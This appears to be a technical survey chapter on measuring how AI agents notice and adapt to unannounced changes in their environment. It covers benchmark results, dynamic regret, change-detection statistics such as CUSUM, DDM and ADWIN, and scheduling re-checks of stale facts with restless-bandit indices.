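Across six models, removing the change raised calibrated accuracy by an average of 6.2 points, supplying evidence raised it by 9.4, and forced probing lowered it by 2.0. With Qwen3.5-9B included, the average changes are +5.3, +10.3 and −1.4 points. The rule still changes when the agents can see their old cases, so the 9.4-point gain mostly reflects how hard it is to work out a rule from one's own experiments.

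That ordinary difficulty is large. Wang and colleagues chose the post-change cases so that the old rule still gives the best action in half of them. An agent that knew the original rule from the start and never noticed the change would therefore choose the best action about 75% of the time. Gemini-3.8-Flash did so 69% of the time.

It also explains why the weakest models gained so little from a stable environment. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 0.6 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 0.1. They hardly did better than chance before the change, so they had learned almost nothing that the change could make false. A tester who looked only at the size of the drop would rank them among the most robust models in the table, so measuring the effect of a change requires agents that can do the task without it.

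For the stronger models, the whole-run average understates the effect of the change, because about half of the cases come before it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's loss of 14.7 points over the whole run corresponds to roughly 29 points on the cases after the change, assuming the model performs equally well in both settings before it. Among the six models that did clearly better than chance, calibrated accuracy dropped by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch under the new rule. In the last two batches, all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

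GPT-6-Sol was one of the six, but removing the change raised its overall score by only 0.6. It tried 99 distinct cases per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't, so the extra work may have kept its accuracy from falling further. Testers should therefore record the number of steps or the cost of each run along with the score. The two settings can also rank models differently. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 5 points higher than GPT-6-Sol in the stationary setting and 9 points lower in the default one.

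One model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 3.9 points lower when it could see its past cases. It invented 17 trial cases per episode, compared with 42 when it couldn't see them, and almost never repeated a case from before the change to check whether its answer was still the same.

AdaExploreBench has no version in which the new rule applies from the start, so part of the 6.2 points could come from new rules that are harder to learn. It also has no version in which the agent is told about the change, which would separate noticing the change from learning the new rule. A factory episode suggests that agents can fail at both. The change replaced one relevant measurement with another and reversed the effect of a production line's output trend. GPT-6-Sol correctly identified the new measurement but kept the old direction for the trend, even though it had tried two cases that differed only in the trend and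 the results showed the reversal.

Wang and colleagues list three limits of their study. The hidden rules are a simplified stand-in for real environments. They measured how much the agents explored, but measured how well they explored only indirectly. All the changes are of one type, so the results don't cover changes of different sizes or, for example, a change from a weighted sum to a priority order.

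### Dynamic regret

Some tasks produce an amount, such as money saved, instead of a pass or a fail. Comparing totals before and after a change can then be badly misleading. In the purchasing example, the agent that never checks other suppliers collects 500 whether or not D improves, so the change appears not to hurt its performance. The agent that tries other suppliers on 6.3% of its orders collects about 755 with the change and 468 without it, so the change appears to help.

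Regret corrects for this by comparing the agent with what was available. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, define dynamic regret as

R = Σ (μ_t* − μ_t(a_t)), summed over t = 1, …, T

where μ_t* is the average yield of the best option in round t, and μ_t(a_t) is that of the option the agent chose. Because the change lifts the best possible total from 500 to 800, it raises the regret of the agent that never checks from 0 to 300, and that of the agent that checks from about 32 to 45.

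The traditional reference is the best single option over the whole run. Here that is supplier D, which yields nothing for 400 orders and 1 for each of the remaining 600, for a total of 600. Against this total, the agent that never checks has a regret of 100, and the one that checks has a regret of about −155. Regret can be negative because the reference uses only one supplier, while the agent can switch.

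By this standard, an agent that checks occasionally scores very well and one that never checks scores in the middle. Measured against the best choice at each moment, the first does reasonably well and the second does very badly. The choice of reference can't change which agent ranks higher on a given schedule, because both agents' totals are subtracted from the same number. But it does affect whether an agent appears to pass, as well as any comparison between schedules.

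For tasks with many linked steps, Run and Ding replace the reward from a single choice with the total reward that a policy can expect from the agent's current state. This reference value often can't be calculated because nobody knows the best policy after the change. NS-Gym instead takes several policies that work well in the old environment, runs them in both environments, and averages the difference in reward. This measures how much a change disrupts agents that don't adapt, but not how close a given agent came to the best possible response.

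### Fairer references

The best choice at each moment is a harsh standard. It requires buying from D on the first order after the improvement, which an agent that wasn't notified could do only by luck. A fairer reference is based on the same information the agent has, or slightly more. The table compares four references for the purchasing example.

| Reference | Total | Regret of never checking | Regret of checking on 6.3% of orders |
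|---|---|---|---|
| Best single supplier | 600 | 100 | −155 |
| Best choice at each moment | 800 | 300 | 45 |
| Hears that another supplier has improved, but not which | 798.5 | 298.5 | 43.5 |
| Tries a random alternative on 6.3% of orders | 755 | 255 | 0 |

The policy that receives notice of the change tries the other four suppliers one by one. It places an average of 1.5 orders with the wrong ones before it finds D.

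With these references, the 300 units that the agent loses by never checking fall into three parts. Finding the right supplier after a notice would cost 1.5, and doing without the notice costs another 43.5. The remaining 255 were avoidable, because a very simple rule with no inside knowledge would have collected them. (That rule does suit this example unusually well, since its rate of checking depends on the number of orders and suppliers.)

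A more general reference is ArmSwitch, a bandit algorithm by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues for changing rewards. It plays the options that could still be the best and drops each one once the results show that it is worse. At random times, it retries dropped options in trials of varying length. When it has dropped every option, it starts again. Its expected regret is at most on the order of √(KT(S + 1)), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of options, T is the number of rounds, and S is the number of times the best option changes. The algorithm doesn't need S as an input, and changes that leave the same option best don't raise the bound.

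With five suppliers, 1,000 orders and one change, the square root is 100. The formula leaves out constants, so 100 isn't a prediction of ArmSwitch's loss. A tester should run ArmSwitch many times on the same schedule and use its average total loss. AdSwitch and MASTER, two earlier algorithms that also don't need to be given the number of changes, can be used the same way.

A good agent may well beat a bandit algorithm used as a reference. The agent that reads a free price list before each order collects all 800, 45 more than the random checker, because the bandit algorithm can't read the list. This is a reason to report a second reference that the agent can't beat, alongside the one it ought to beat.

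Bandit algorithms don't apply to many tasks, such as repairing a program, because these aren't repeated choices among a few options. The agent can instead be compared with itself. In the chair-buying task, it did 17 points worse when the change was silent than when a message announced it.

### Finding out which skill is missing

The five versions show how much a silent change lowers the agent's performance, but not which skill the agent lacks. Run and Ding propose a set of tests to identify the missing skill, each designed so that an agent can't pass by using a particular shortcut.

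| Test | What changes | Shortcut that no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| Reward switch | The goal or preference, while everything looks the same | Recognizing the task by its appearance |
| Dynamics drift | What each action leads to | Repeating action sequences that used to work |
| Action remapping | The meaning of the available actions | Assuming that a tool's name always means the same thing |
| Recurrence | An earlier situation returns | Trusting only recent evidence |
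| Stale-memory attack | The tester adds convincing but outdated evidence | Relying on a longer memory |
| Delayed feedback | The change shows up only in late results | Reacting to the latest reward |
| Generated stream | A program produces many scheduled changes | Learning a small set of changes by heart |

The other tests need to be paired with the recurrence test. An agent that discards all its old notes whenever something looks different could do well on the reward switch, but it would have to relearn everything when the old goal came back.

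To find out whether old evidence is the problem, Run and Ding recommend giving the agent the same situation after the change with different histories, one containing only valid evidence and another that adds outdated evidence. The histories should otherwise match, so the tester should replace any deleted item with neutral text of the same length. The outdated item should also have been excellent advice before the change, because agents easily ignore weak evidence and the test would then reveal little.

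They also suggest a baseline in which the tester removes the history from before the change. If the agent does well with the shortened history and badly with the full one, it can do the task but has trouble detecting the change or sorting its evidence. In a long task, though, the earlier history also includes things the agent still needs, such as the manager's approval or a list of orders already placed, so it is safer to remove only the facts that have become false. Suppose that deleting the old $90 price from the chair-buying agent's notes, without sending a message, raised its success rate from 61% to 76%. The agent would then be looking up the price again because it no longer had one, and the outdated note would account for 15 of the 17 points.

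## Measuring how soon the agent notices a change

An agent that adapts well once it notices a change can still perform much worse if it notices late. The detection delay is the number of steps between the change and the first sign that the agent has noticed it. The tester also needs the false-alarm rate, which is how often the agent acts as if something had changed when nothing relevant had.

A tester should report the delay together with the false alarms from unchanged runs and sham changes, because an agent can get a perfect score on either measure and still be useless. An agent that declares a change at every step has the shortest possible delay, and one that never declares a change has no false alarms. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) explain in *Beyond boundaries* that a "trigger-happy" detector raises too many false alarms, while one that is too cautious reacts late.

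### Counting failures with CUSUM

The standard method for detecting a change in a stream of results is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. It watches whether recent results fit the situation after a change better than the situation before it. Suppose an agent's steps succeed 90% of the time before a change and 60% afterwards. CUSUM then works as follows:

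1. Score each result by the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before. A failure is four times as likely after the change (40% against 10%), so it scores ln 4, or 1.39. A success scores ln(0.6/0.9), or −0.41.
2. Add the score to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

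In symbols, with f₀ and f₁ for the probabilities before and after the change, the total after result x_n is

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ln(f₁(x_n) / f₀(x_n)))

A failure counts a little over three times as much as a success, so a counter that adds 3 for each failure and subtracts 1 for each success works nearly as well. If the alarm is set at 10, the results fail, succeed, fail, fail, succeed, fail move the counter to 3, 2, 5, 8, 7 and 10, and the alarm goes off.

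The reset to zero prevents good performance before a change from delaying its detection. Without the reset, the counter would fall by an average of 0.6 per step before the change, reaching about −240 after 400 steps. Once the success rate dropped to 60%, the counter would rise by an average of 0.6 per step and need about another 400 steps just to return to zero.

The table gives the counter's average performance at four thresholds, assuming independent results. The delays assume that the counter is at zero when the change occurs. This is the worst case for CUSUM, as Veeravalli and Banerjee prove in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012).

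| Alarm threshold | Steps between false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 211 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 949 | 14.4 |
| 13 | 4,294 | 19.3 |

The best threshold depends on how harmful a late detection is compared with a false alarm. If changes come about every 500 steps, a threshold of 4 detects a change 8.7 steps sooner on average than a threshold of 10, but it raises about ten more false alarms per change. It is the better choice only if a false alarm does less harm than one step of working with outdated information. Similarly, an agent that notices changes sooner than another but raises more false alarms may have a lower threshold rather than a better ability to detect changes.

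### The limit on speed

No detector can escape this trade-off. The mathematician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are very rare, the shortest achievable delay is about

ln(γ) / I

where γ is the average number of steps between false alarms and I is the information that each result carries about the change. (The delay here is an average, for the least favourable moment and history.) In the example,

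I = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311

in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. With one false alarm per 1,000 steps, the formula gives 6.91 / 0.311, or about 22 steps.

That value is a rough estimate, not a true minimum, because the simple counter needs only 14.4 steps at almost the same false-alarm rate. The formula omits a constant that Veeravalli and Banerjee include in their version of the limit, and this constant matters when delays are this short. At all four thresholds in the table, the formula overestimates the delay by about seven or eight steps. It is more reliable for estimating how the delay grows, which is by about 7.4 steps for each tenfold reduction in false alarms. A tester who needs an accurate figure should simulate a detector on the same kind of results.

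By either figure, an agent that sees only successes and failures shouldn't be blamed for not noticing the change by step 5. By then, about a third of runs have had at most one failure since the change. An agent that reliably reacted that fast would also raise a false alarm every few dozen steps.

The size of the change affects the delay even more than the false-alarm rate does. If success fell only from 90% to 85%, each result would provide 0.012 nats of evidence, and the formula would give a delay of about 565 steps, which is longer than many runs. When the change is large enough, one result can be enough to detect it. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), people and macaques chose between an option that always paid and one that never did. The two options occasionally swapped, and the first missing reward proved that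 they had. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices and macaques after 71%. An agent that gets the message "column not found" has similarly clear evidence of a change and should not send the same query again.

Some changes don't show up in the agent's own results. In the purchasing example, orders with supplier A give no information about D's improvement, so the formula gives an infinite delay. The tester should then split the delay into the time until the agent first sees evidence of the change and the time from then until it reacts. The agent that tries other suppliers on 6.3% of its orders is slow to find D, taking about 63 orders, but not slow to react once it has.

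The same split also helps when evidence of the change appears only occasionally. If the agent uses the less reliable tool in only one step in ten, a detector that needs 14 uses of the tool needs about 140 steps.

### Changes the agent never notices

An average delay can look good because it leaves out the changes the agent missed. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested detectors that watch a language model's output for the point where it starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the best kind of detector took 11 to 13 tokens to react. But it caught fewer than a third of the cases, and including the missed ones raised the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

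Lorden's formula gives a limit of 1.3 tokens for this problem. Itkin attributes most of the gap between this limit and the detector's actual delay to the detector's scores, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the signals it received. The limit is therefore useful for comparison even when no detector comes close to it, because a large gap means that the detector leaves much of the available evidence unused.

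The share of changes an agent notices within, say, 10, 30 and 100 steps is a clearer measure than a single average delay. The tester then doesn't have to invent a delay for runs that ended before the agent noticed anything.

A false alarm rate also needs a stated unit, such as per step or per run. Itkin points out that a 1% chance of a false alarm per document of about 120 tokens is roughly 100 times as strict as a 1% chance per token. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 steps, about 26% of 300-step runs would contain at least one.

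### DDM and ADWIN

CUSUM requires the success rates before and after the change, and a tester often knows neither. Two detectors from research on concept drift don't require these rates.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, tracks the failure rate since monitoring began. After i results with failure rate p, it calculates the standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals a change when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min. DDM assumes that the failure rate stays level or falls as the system learns, unless something changes.

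ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", was Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà's answer in 2007 to the question of how much history to keep. It holds a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part, with n₀ results, and a newer part, with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / 2), where n = n₀ + n₁,

it declares a change and drops the older results. The setting δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. ADWIN makes no assumption about the rates themselves, and it reacts to improvements as well as declines.

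The two respond to a long stable period in opposite ways. Suppose failures come exactly at their average rates and jump from 10% to 40%. After 100 stable steps, DDM needs about 24 more to declare the change. After 1,000 stable steps it needs about 66, because the long good record dilutes the new failures. ADWIN, with δ at 1%, needs about 183 steps in the first case but only 78 in the second, since a longer record gives it a firmer average to compare against. (These figures don't show which detector is better, because their false-alarm rates differ. Common software versions of ADWIN also use a more sensitive test.)

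In their basic forms, all three detectors assume that results are independent, but an agent's results often aren't. One wrong entry in its notes can cause ten failures in a row even though nothing in the environment has changed. Testers can correct for this by running the detector on control runs without a change and raising the threshold until false alarms are as rare as they want.

### A simple test with one reversal

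Psychologists have long used reversal learning, in which the better of two options becomes the worse one, to measure how people and animals notice unannounced changes. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) gave this kind of test to Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. For the first 50 trials, option 1 had an 80% chance of giving a reward and option 2 had a 20% chance. The odds then swapped without notice for the rest of the test. The model could see its earlier choices and their results. The researchers ran the test with 32 random seeds and plotted how often the model chose option 1 on each trial.

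Centaur's choices shifted only weakly after the swap. With some seeds it kept choosing option 1 to the end, and with others it chose each option about half the time, as if at random. Llama 3.1-70B, a general model from the same family, reversed its choices more clearly. These are older models, but the test design is easy to reuse.

CUSUM shows how much of the delay could be due to limited evidence. With these odds, it amounts to keeping a count that rises by 1 after each unrewarded choice and falls by 1 after each rewarded one, but never goes below zero. A player who switched when the count reached 3 would, on average, notice the swap after about 4.5 trials and have one false alarm every 135 trials. A lack of evidence therefore can't explain the runs in which Centaur never switched in the second half.

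The study also shows why a tester shouldn't rely on average accuracy. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the next choice of a simulated player that did adapt. But even a rule that always predicts "the same as last time" does reasonably well at that, since it is wrong mainly around the switch. Averaging over all the trials gives little weight to the few around the switch, which are the ones that matter here.

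The swap always came halfway through. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a less predictable schedule of 10 to 16 blocks, each with a random length of 15 to 32 trials. It also labels the items with made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq", and draws new ones for every session so that a model can't use associations from its training.

The kinds of errors an agent makes after a change also matter. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a card-sorting test in which players match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice after eight correct matches in a row. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all beat the 120 human players, and DeepSeek-R1 equalled them. But most of the four winners' errors came from sticking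 to the old rule, whereas people made more errors of other kinds.

An agent that makes more old-rule errors than other errors may still be noticing changes quickly. Even a perfect player will usually make one old-rule error after each change, because nothing reveals the change until a match fails. Two rules then remain, and half the time the player picks the wrong one, which adds an error of a different kind. It would therefore make about twice as many old-rule errors as other errors. A tester should subtract the unavoidable first error after each change before counting the remaining old-rule errors as failures to notice.

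### What counts as noticing

In these tests the agent makes the same choice repeatedly, so a switch is easy to see. In a long task, the tester has to decide what counts as a sign that the agent has noticed the change. The sign could be what the agent does, what it answers when asked, or what it writes in its reasoning.

Behaviour is the most important of these because only actions affect the result, but it is ambiguous. An agent can switch suppliers by chance, or notice a price rise and sensibly wait for approval before acting. Control runs, in which nothing changes, help account for chance switches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent contacts another supplier within 20 steps of the change in 65% of runs, and over the same steps in 20% of control runs. If chance contacts are independent of noticing, the agent noticed the change in about 56% of runs, since 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.56)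 ≈ 0.65.

Ye's experiment with groups of interchangeable tools shows that an agent's behaviour can be a misleading sign of whether it noticed a change. The main score takes the share of calls that went to the working group for each change and multiplies these shares together. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.14 in July 2026, yet it completed 87% of its turns when a group that had never worked before became the reliable one, because it often called the working tools alongside the broken ones. Ye then added an instruction to reuse whatever had worked most recently and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and deepseek-v4-pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while mimo-v2.5 and gemini-3.5-flash-lite hardly improved. The first two models could evidently use the failure messages, but without the instruction they didn't narrow their choice of tools in response.

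To find out what an agent believes, the tester can pause the run, copy it, question the copy and discard it, so the original continues without having seen the question. In AdaExploreBench, Wang and colleagues similarly keep their questions out of the run's later context, but they ask them at only two points, just before the change and at the end, so their change-recognition score can't show when an agent noticed. With saved copies, a tester can narrow down the moment by repeatedly questioning the copy from the middle of the remaining interval. Six rounds of questions are enough for a stretch of 64 steps, provided the agent doesn't return to its earlier belief.

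The weakness of questioning a copy of the agent is that the question can prompt the thought the tester is looking for. A copy asked "Has anything changed?" may recheck its evidence and notice a price rise that the original overlooked. "What will A charge for the next chair?" is less of a hint. The copy should have no access to tools, so that it can't look up the answer. Even then, its reply shows what the agent could work out from the evidence it already has, which may be more than it worked out by itself.

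A tester can read an agent's written reasoning without interrupting the agent, and may find the exact step at which it first mentions a change. Programs can search large amounts of this reasoning. Ye searched 79,335 passages from two models for words suggesting that the models suspected a test, and found 37 explicit mentions, all from mimo-v2.5. A tester could search the same way for phrases such as "no longer works". But a word search misses unexpected wording, and some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning or none at all. Reasoning is also an incomplete record of what determines a model's actions. An agent may switch suppliers without saying why, or routinely write "the price may have changed" before every order. Testers can use control runs to see how common such routine remarks are.

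When the three signs appear at different steps, their order helps explain the delay. If a copy of the agent gives the new price at step 410 but the original keeps ordering from the old supplier until step 450, the agent had the evidence and didn't use it. If the copy still gives the old price at step 450, the agent either never saw the evidence or didn't understand it.

### Detecting changes in deployed agents

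A company can run the same detectors on a deployed agent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes choosing a score that reflects the quality of the work, estimating how the score normally behaves, and raising an alarm when it departs from that behavior for long enough. The company can then start a human review, switch to a fallback system or suspend one feature.

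The detector also provides a standard for judging the agent. If CUSUM raises an alarm after 15 results and the agent, which saw the same results, carries on unchanged for another 100, the agent is missing something that a simple counter can find. The alarm doesn't identify the cause, which Xie notes could be a change in the users' requests, the model, the tools or the rules for refusing requests. A fixed definition of normal behaviour can also become outdated if the agent learns on the job.

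A grader scores a test immediately, but at work a company may not learn for days whether an order was right. This wait adds to the delay in noticing a change. If an agent completes 20 orders a day and each outcome takes five days to arrive, the agent will have completed 100 more orders before the first result from after the change comes in. The counter with a threshold of 10 then needs about 14 results to detect the change.

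Often, the company never learns most outcomes. If staff check a random tenth of the orders, the same counter takes about 144 orders to detect the change instead of 14. False alarms also become ten times rarer, so the company can lower the threshold. A threshold of 6 gives an average delay of about 75 orders and a false alarm every 919 orders.

A biased sample can mislead the company, while a random one only slows detection. Suppose customers confirm good orders immediately but take five days to report bad ones. The latest five days will always look perfect, even if half of the orders were wrong. If customers instead report bad orders quickly and never confirm good ones, the latest results will look worse than they are. The company can avoid both errors by comparing orders of the same age. For example, it can count the failures that customers report within five days of each order, both now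 and in the reference period.

Some signals are available immediately, such as tool errors, repeated attempts and corrections by staff. They shorten the delay but are less reliable, since an agent may need more attempts only because its orders have become more complicated. A company can use them to decide which orders to check first, and wait for the results before concluding that the agent's work has got worse. It should also keep checking a random sample, because an agent that confidently buys at the wrong price produces no errors, retries or complaints.

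## Measuring what the agent re-checks and when

An agent that reacts quickly to new evidence will still respond late to a change if it doesn't check for one. On a long task, it may have read a price at step 12, a delivery time at step 30 and a contract at step 45, and worked on something else since. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) calls a reading stale if it is still in the agent's context but reading the same source again would now give a different result. In the paper's example, a coding agent reads that orders of at least $100 ship free. Somebody lowers the threshold to $50 while the agent is busy, and the agent then answers that a $60 order doesn't qualify.

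Re-reading everything before every step would prevent the agent from acting on outdated facts, but it would take up most of the agent's time. A tester therefore needs a standard for which facts the agent should have re-checked, and when.

### Facts as a restless bandit

In the classic bandit problem, an option's state doesn't change while nobody plays it. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle dropped that assumption in the restless bandit, where options keep changing while the player attends to others. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reports that one of Whittle's examples was a group of aircraft tracking enemy submarines.

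The facts in an agent's notes fit this description. Each fact is an option, and checking it is a play. The option's state is the age of the agent's information about that fact, which a check resets to zero. Every step without a check adds one to the age and makes it more likely that the fact has changed. Niño-Mora's review covers similar models for deciding which saved copies of web pages to refresh and which messages to send first to keep a network's information fresh.

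### How often to check one fact

Suppose an agent relies on a single fact at every step. Let c be the penalty for each check, L the penalty for each step in which the agent acts on an outdated value, and r the chance per step that the fact changes. Assume that the fact never returns to an earlier value and that the agent can detect a change only by checking.

If the agent checks every n steps, checking costs c/n per step. The chance that the value is outdated k steps after a check is about rk, as long as that is small, so it averages rn/2 over the interval. The total is

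cost per step = c/n + Lrn/2

Longer intervals lower the first term and raise the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

n = √(2c/(Lr))

The table applies the formula to three facts, with invented values of c = 0.05 and L = 0.5.

| Chance of change per step | Best interval (steps) | Time spent with an outdated value | Checks that find a change | Cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
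| 0.01 | 4.5 | 2.2% | 4.4% | 22 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 7 |
| 0.0001 | 45 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 2 |

A fact that changes a hundred times less often needs checking only ten times less often. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the loss by just 25%, so the interval doesn't need to be exact. Using one interval for all three facts raises the loss more, from 32 to 41 per 1,000 steps, even at the best single interval of about 7 steps.

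The rule needs adjusting when its assumptions fail. If acting on an outdated value produces an error message, the agent learns of the change anyway and can check less often. An agent that needs a fact only once should check it just before using it, if the chance of a change times the loss from missing it exceeds the cost of the check. In the chair-buying task, missing the price rise costs $1,200, so a check that costs the equivalent of $1 is worthwhile when the chance of a rise exceeds 1 in 1,200.

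### Choosing among facts with the Whittle index

Solving the same formula for the cost of a check gives a fact's Whittle index, the cost at which checking and not checking are equally good. If the agent last read the fact *a* steps ago, the index is about Lra²/2. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (2015) describes the index as a fair charge for playing an option, or equivalently a subsidy for leaving it alone.

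When an agent can make only a few checks, Whittle's rule is to check the facts with the highest indices. Suppose the agent read the first fact in the table 10 steps ago, the second 20 steps ago and the third 60 steps ago. Their indices are 0.25, 0.10 and 0.09. The agent should start with the first fact, even though it read that one most recently. All three indices exceed the cost of 0.05, so all three checks are worth making if the agent has time.

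Whittle derived the index by relaxing the requirement of exactly M checks at every step to an average of M per step. Applying the same penalty to every check can enforce that average, and deciding when to check each fact then becomes a separate, much easier problem.

The index exists only if the option is "indexable", which means that raising the penalty for checking never makes checking the best choice in a state where waiting was best. The facts here meet this condition, because a higher penalty always means a longer wait. *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits* (2020) covers the special case of options that restart when the player acts on them, as a fact's age does after a check. Other options can be much harder to analyse.

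An index can also exist without leading to good decisions. Whittle conjectured that the rule would be nearly optimal with many options. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, proved this on the condition that the equation describing the rule's average behaviour settles into the same equilibrium from any starting point. They also found a case where the rule falls short, but their calculations suggested that such cases are extremely rare and the losses tiny. *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) points out that most studies using the index don't prove it is near-optimal for their problem. The guarantee also applies only to large numbers of options, so it doesn't cover an agent with five facts to re-check.

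Still, there is no practical way to calculate the perfect schedule in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1999) proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Queuing Network Control* that the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Niño-Mora notes that the problem remains this hard even if every change is predictable. The index rule is therefore a more reasonable reference for an agent than the true optimum.

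### Age, stale actions and wasted checks

To measure re-checking, the tester takes each consequential action, such as an order or a payment, and lists the facts it depends on. The log of tool calls shows when the agent last read each fact, and the simulator records when each one changed.

The first measure compares the age of the agent's information about a fact at each decision with the best interval for re-checking that fact. Information that is 14 steps old is fresh enough for a fact that changes once in 10,000 steps, but about three times too old for one that changes once in 100.

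The second measure is the share of consequential actions that the agent takes on stale facts. The target isn't zero, because even the best schedule in the example leaves the fastest-changing fact outdated 2.2% of the time.

The third is the number of wasted checks. A check is best counted as wasted if the agent makes it well before the best interval is up, without any new evidence to prompt it. A check that finds nothing new isn't necessarily wasted, because more than 95% of the checks in the best schedule find nothing new.

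As with detection delay and false alarms, a tester should report stale actions and wasted checks together. Adding the losses from checking to the losses from stale facts combines them into one total. Comparing the two losses shows whether the agent checks too often or too rarely, even if the tester doesn't know r, because they are equal under the best schedule. If an agent loses ten times as much to stale facts as to checking, its intervals between checks are about √10, or 3.2, times too long.

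An agent can give a wrong answer because its facts are stale or because it reasons badly. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) separates these causes by grading every answer twice, once against the current facts and once against the facts at the time the system last retrieved them. An answer that matches the earlier facts but not the current ones is a freshness error, and an answer that is wrong both times is a reasoning error. This method can miss stale facts when the agent also reasons badly, or when an outdated value happens to give the right answer, so it complements the share of stale actions rather than replacing it.

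In one test, a system built on Nemotron-3-Ultra answered 180 questions about a simulated company's software licences. It refreshed fast-changing data daily and other data every 7 or 30 days. The system made 7 freshness errors when its saved data had been set up one day earlier, and 4 when it had been set up 28 days earlier. With refreshing turned off, it made 45 errors at 28 days. Testers should therefore measure the age of saved data from its last refresh, not from the start of the run.

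An agent can also re-read a fact and still use the old value, because both the old and new values are in its memory. *StaleBench* (2026) tests this separately by storing both values and checking which one the agent's memory system retrieves. The old value must not carry a label such as "outdated", or the system can rely on the label. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), removing such a label lowered the accuracy of ordinary retrieval methods by up to 14 percentage points.

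### How agents treat old tool results

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents check too much or too little. It uses 1,864 conversations in which an agent has looked something up, such as a share price or a regulation, and the user later asks a question that depends on it. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the question. At least five people judged whether the agent should look again, and the test keeps only the 3,016 cases on which they clearly agreed. The score averages the share of necessary checks that the agent makes and the share of unnecessary checks that it avoids, so an agent that always checks, or never does, scores 50%.

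None of the 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps made most models check more often, both when a check was needed and when it wasn't. Models also checked more in longer conversations, which suggests that they judged the age of information by the number of messages rather than by the time elapsed. The test treats people's preferences as correct, but people may want more or fewer checks than are worthwhile.

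Xu and colleagues recorded how often agents consulted the documentation in their test with a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Agents new to a service did so before making their first change in every run where only the documentation named the fields. Agents that had already completed a similar task did so in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Skipping the documentation can be sensible if services rarely change. But even when the tool definition already listed the new fields or values, so that checking required no extra work, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 49% of runs.

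Liu, Fang and Qian tested whether a warning leads agents to look again. Their 40 tasks are questions about documents in a folder. The benchmark falsifies a sentence before the run and restores the original after the agent has read the false version, so the agent needs the restored version to answer correctly. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in October 2026.

| Model | No warning | Alert that the file changed | Agent must view the change | Harness updates the context |
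|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

All three models solved all 40 tasks when nothing changed. The first column shows the harm that stale facts do, but it is a poor measure of the agents' judgement, because no sensible schedule would have an agent re-read a file moments after reading it. The alert is a fairer test because it gives the agent a strong reason to re-read. GLM 5.2 re-read a file after the alert in 18 runs and answered correctly in 17 of them. It answered correctly in 6 of the 22 runs where it did not re-read a file after the alert.

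Having the harness update the context worked best and used fewer tokens than making the agent view the change. But this method corrects only the original readings, not the summaries and plans the agent based on them. On a long task, the agent may use those summaries and plans instead of the readings.

A count of stale actions can be misleading if it ignores the length of the run. In August 2026, *ScrambleToolBench* counted how often agents used a tool name that had stopped working. Qwen 3.6 27B did so 3.67 times per task, Claude Sonnet 5 2.33 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. When the benchmark combined this change with its other difficulties, the count for Claude Sonnet 5 rose to 5.32, but the counts for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell because those two models gave up earlier. Dividing each count by the number of actions would reduce this problem.

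### SentinelBench

Sometimes an agent can only wait for a change. *SentinelBench* (Kunzler Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks on ten simulated websites, where scripted events occur over ten minutes. In 38 passive tasks, the agent only has to report an event, such as a share price reaching $500. In 42 active tasks, it also has to act, for example by opening messages to look for an attachment or applying for a job. In the other 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. Without these 20 tasks, an agent could pass many passive tasks by claiming success just before time runs out.

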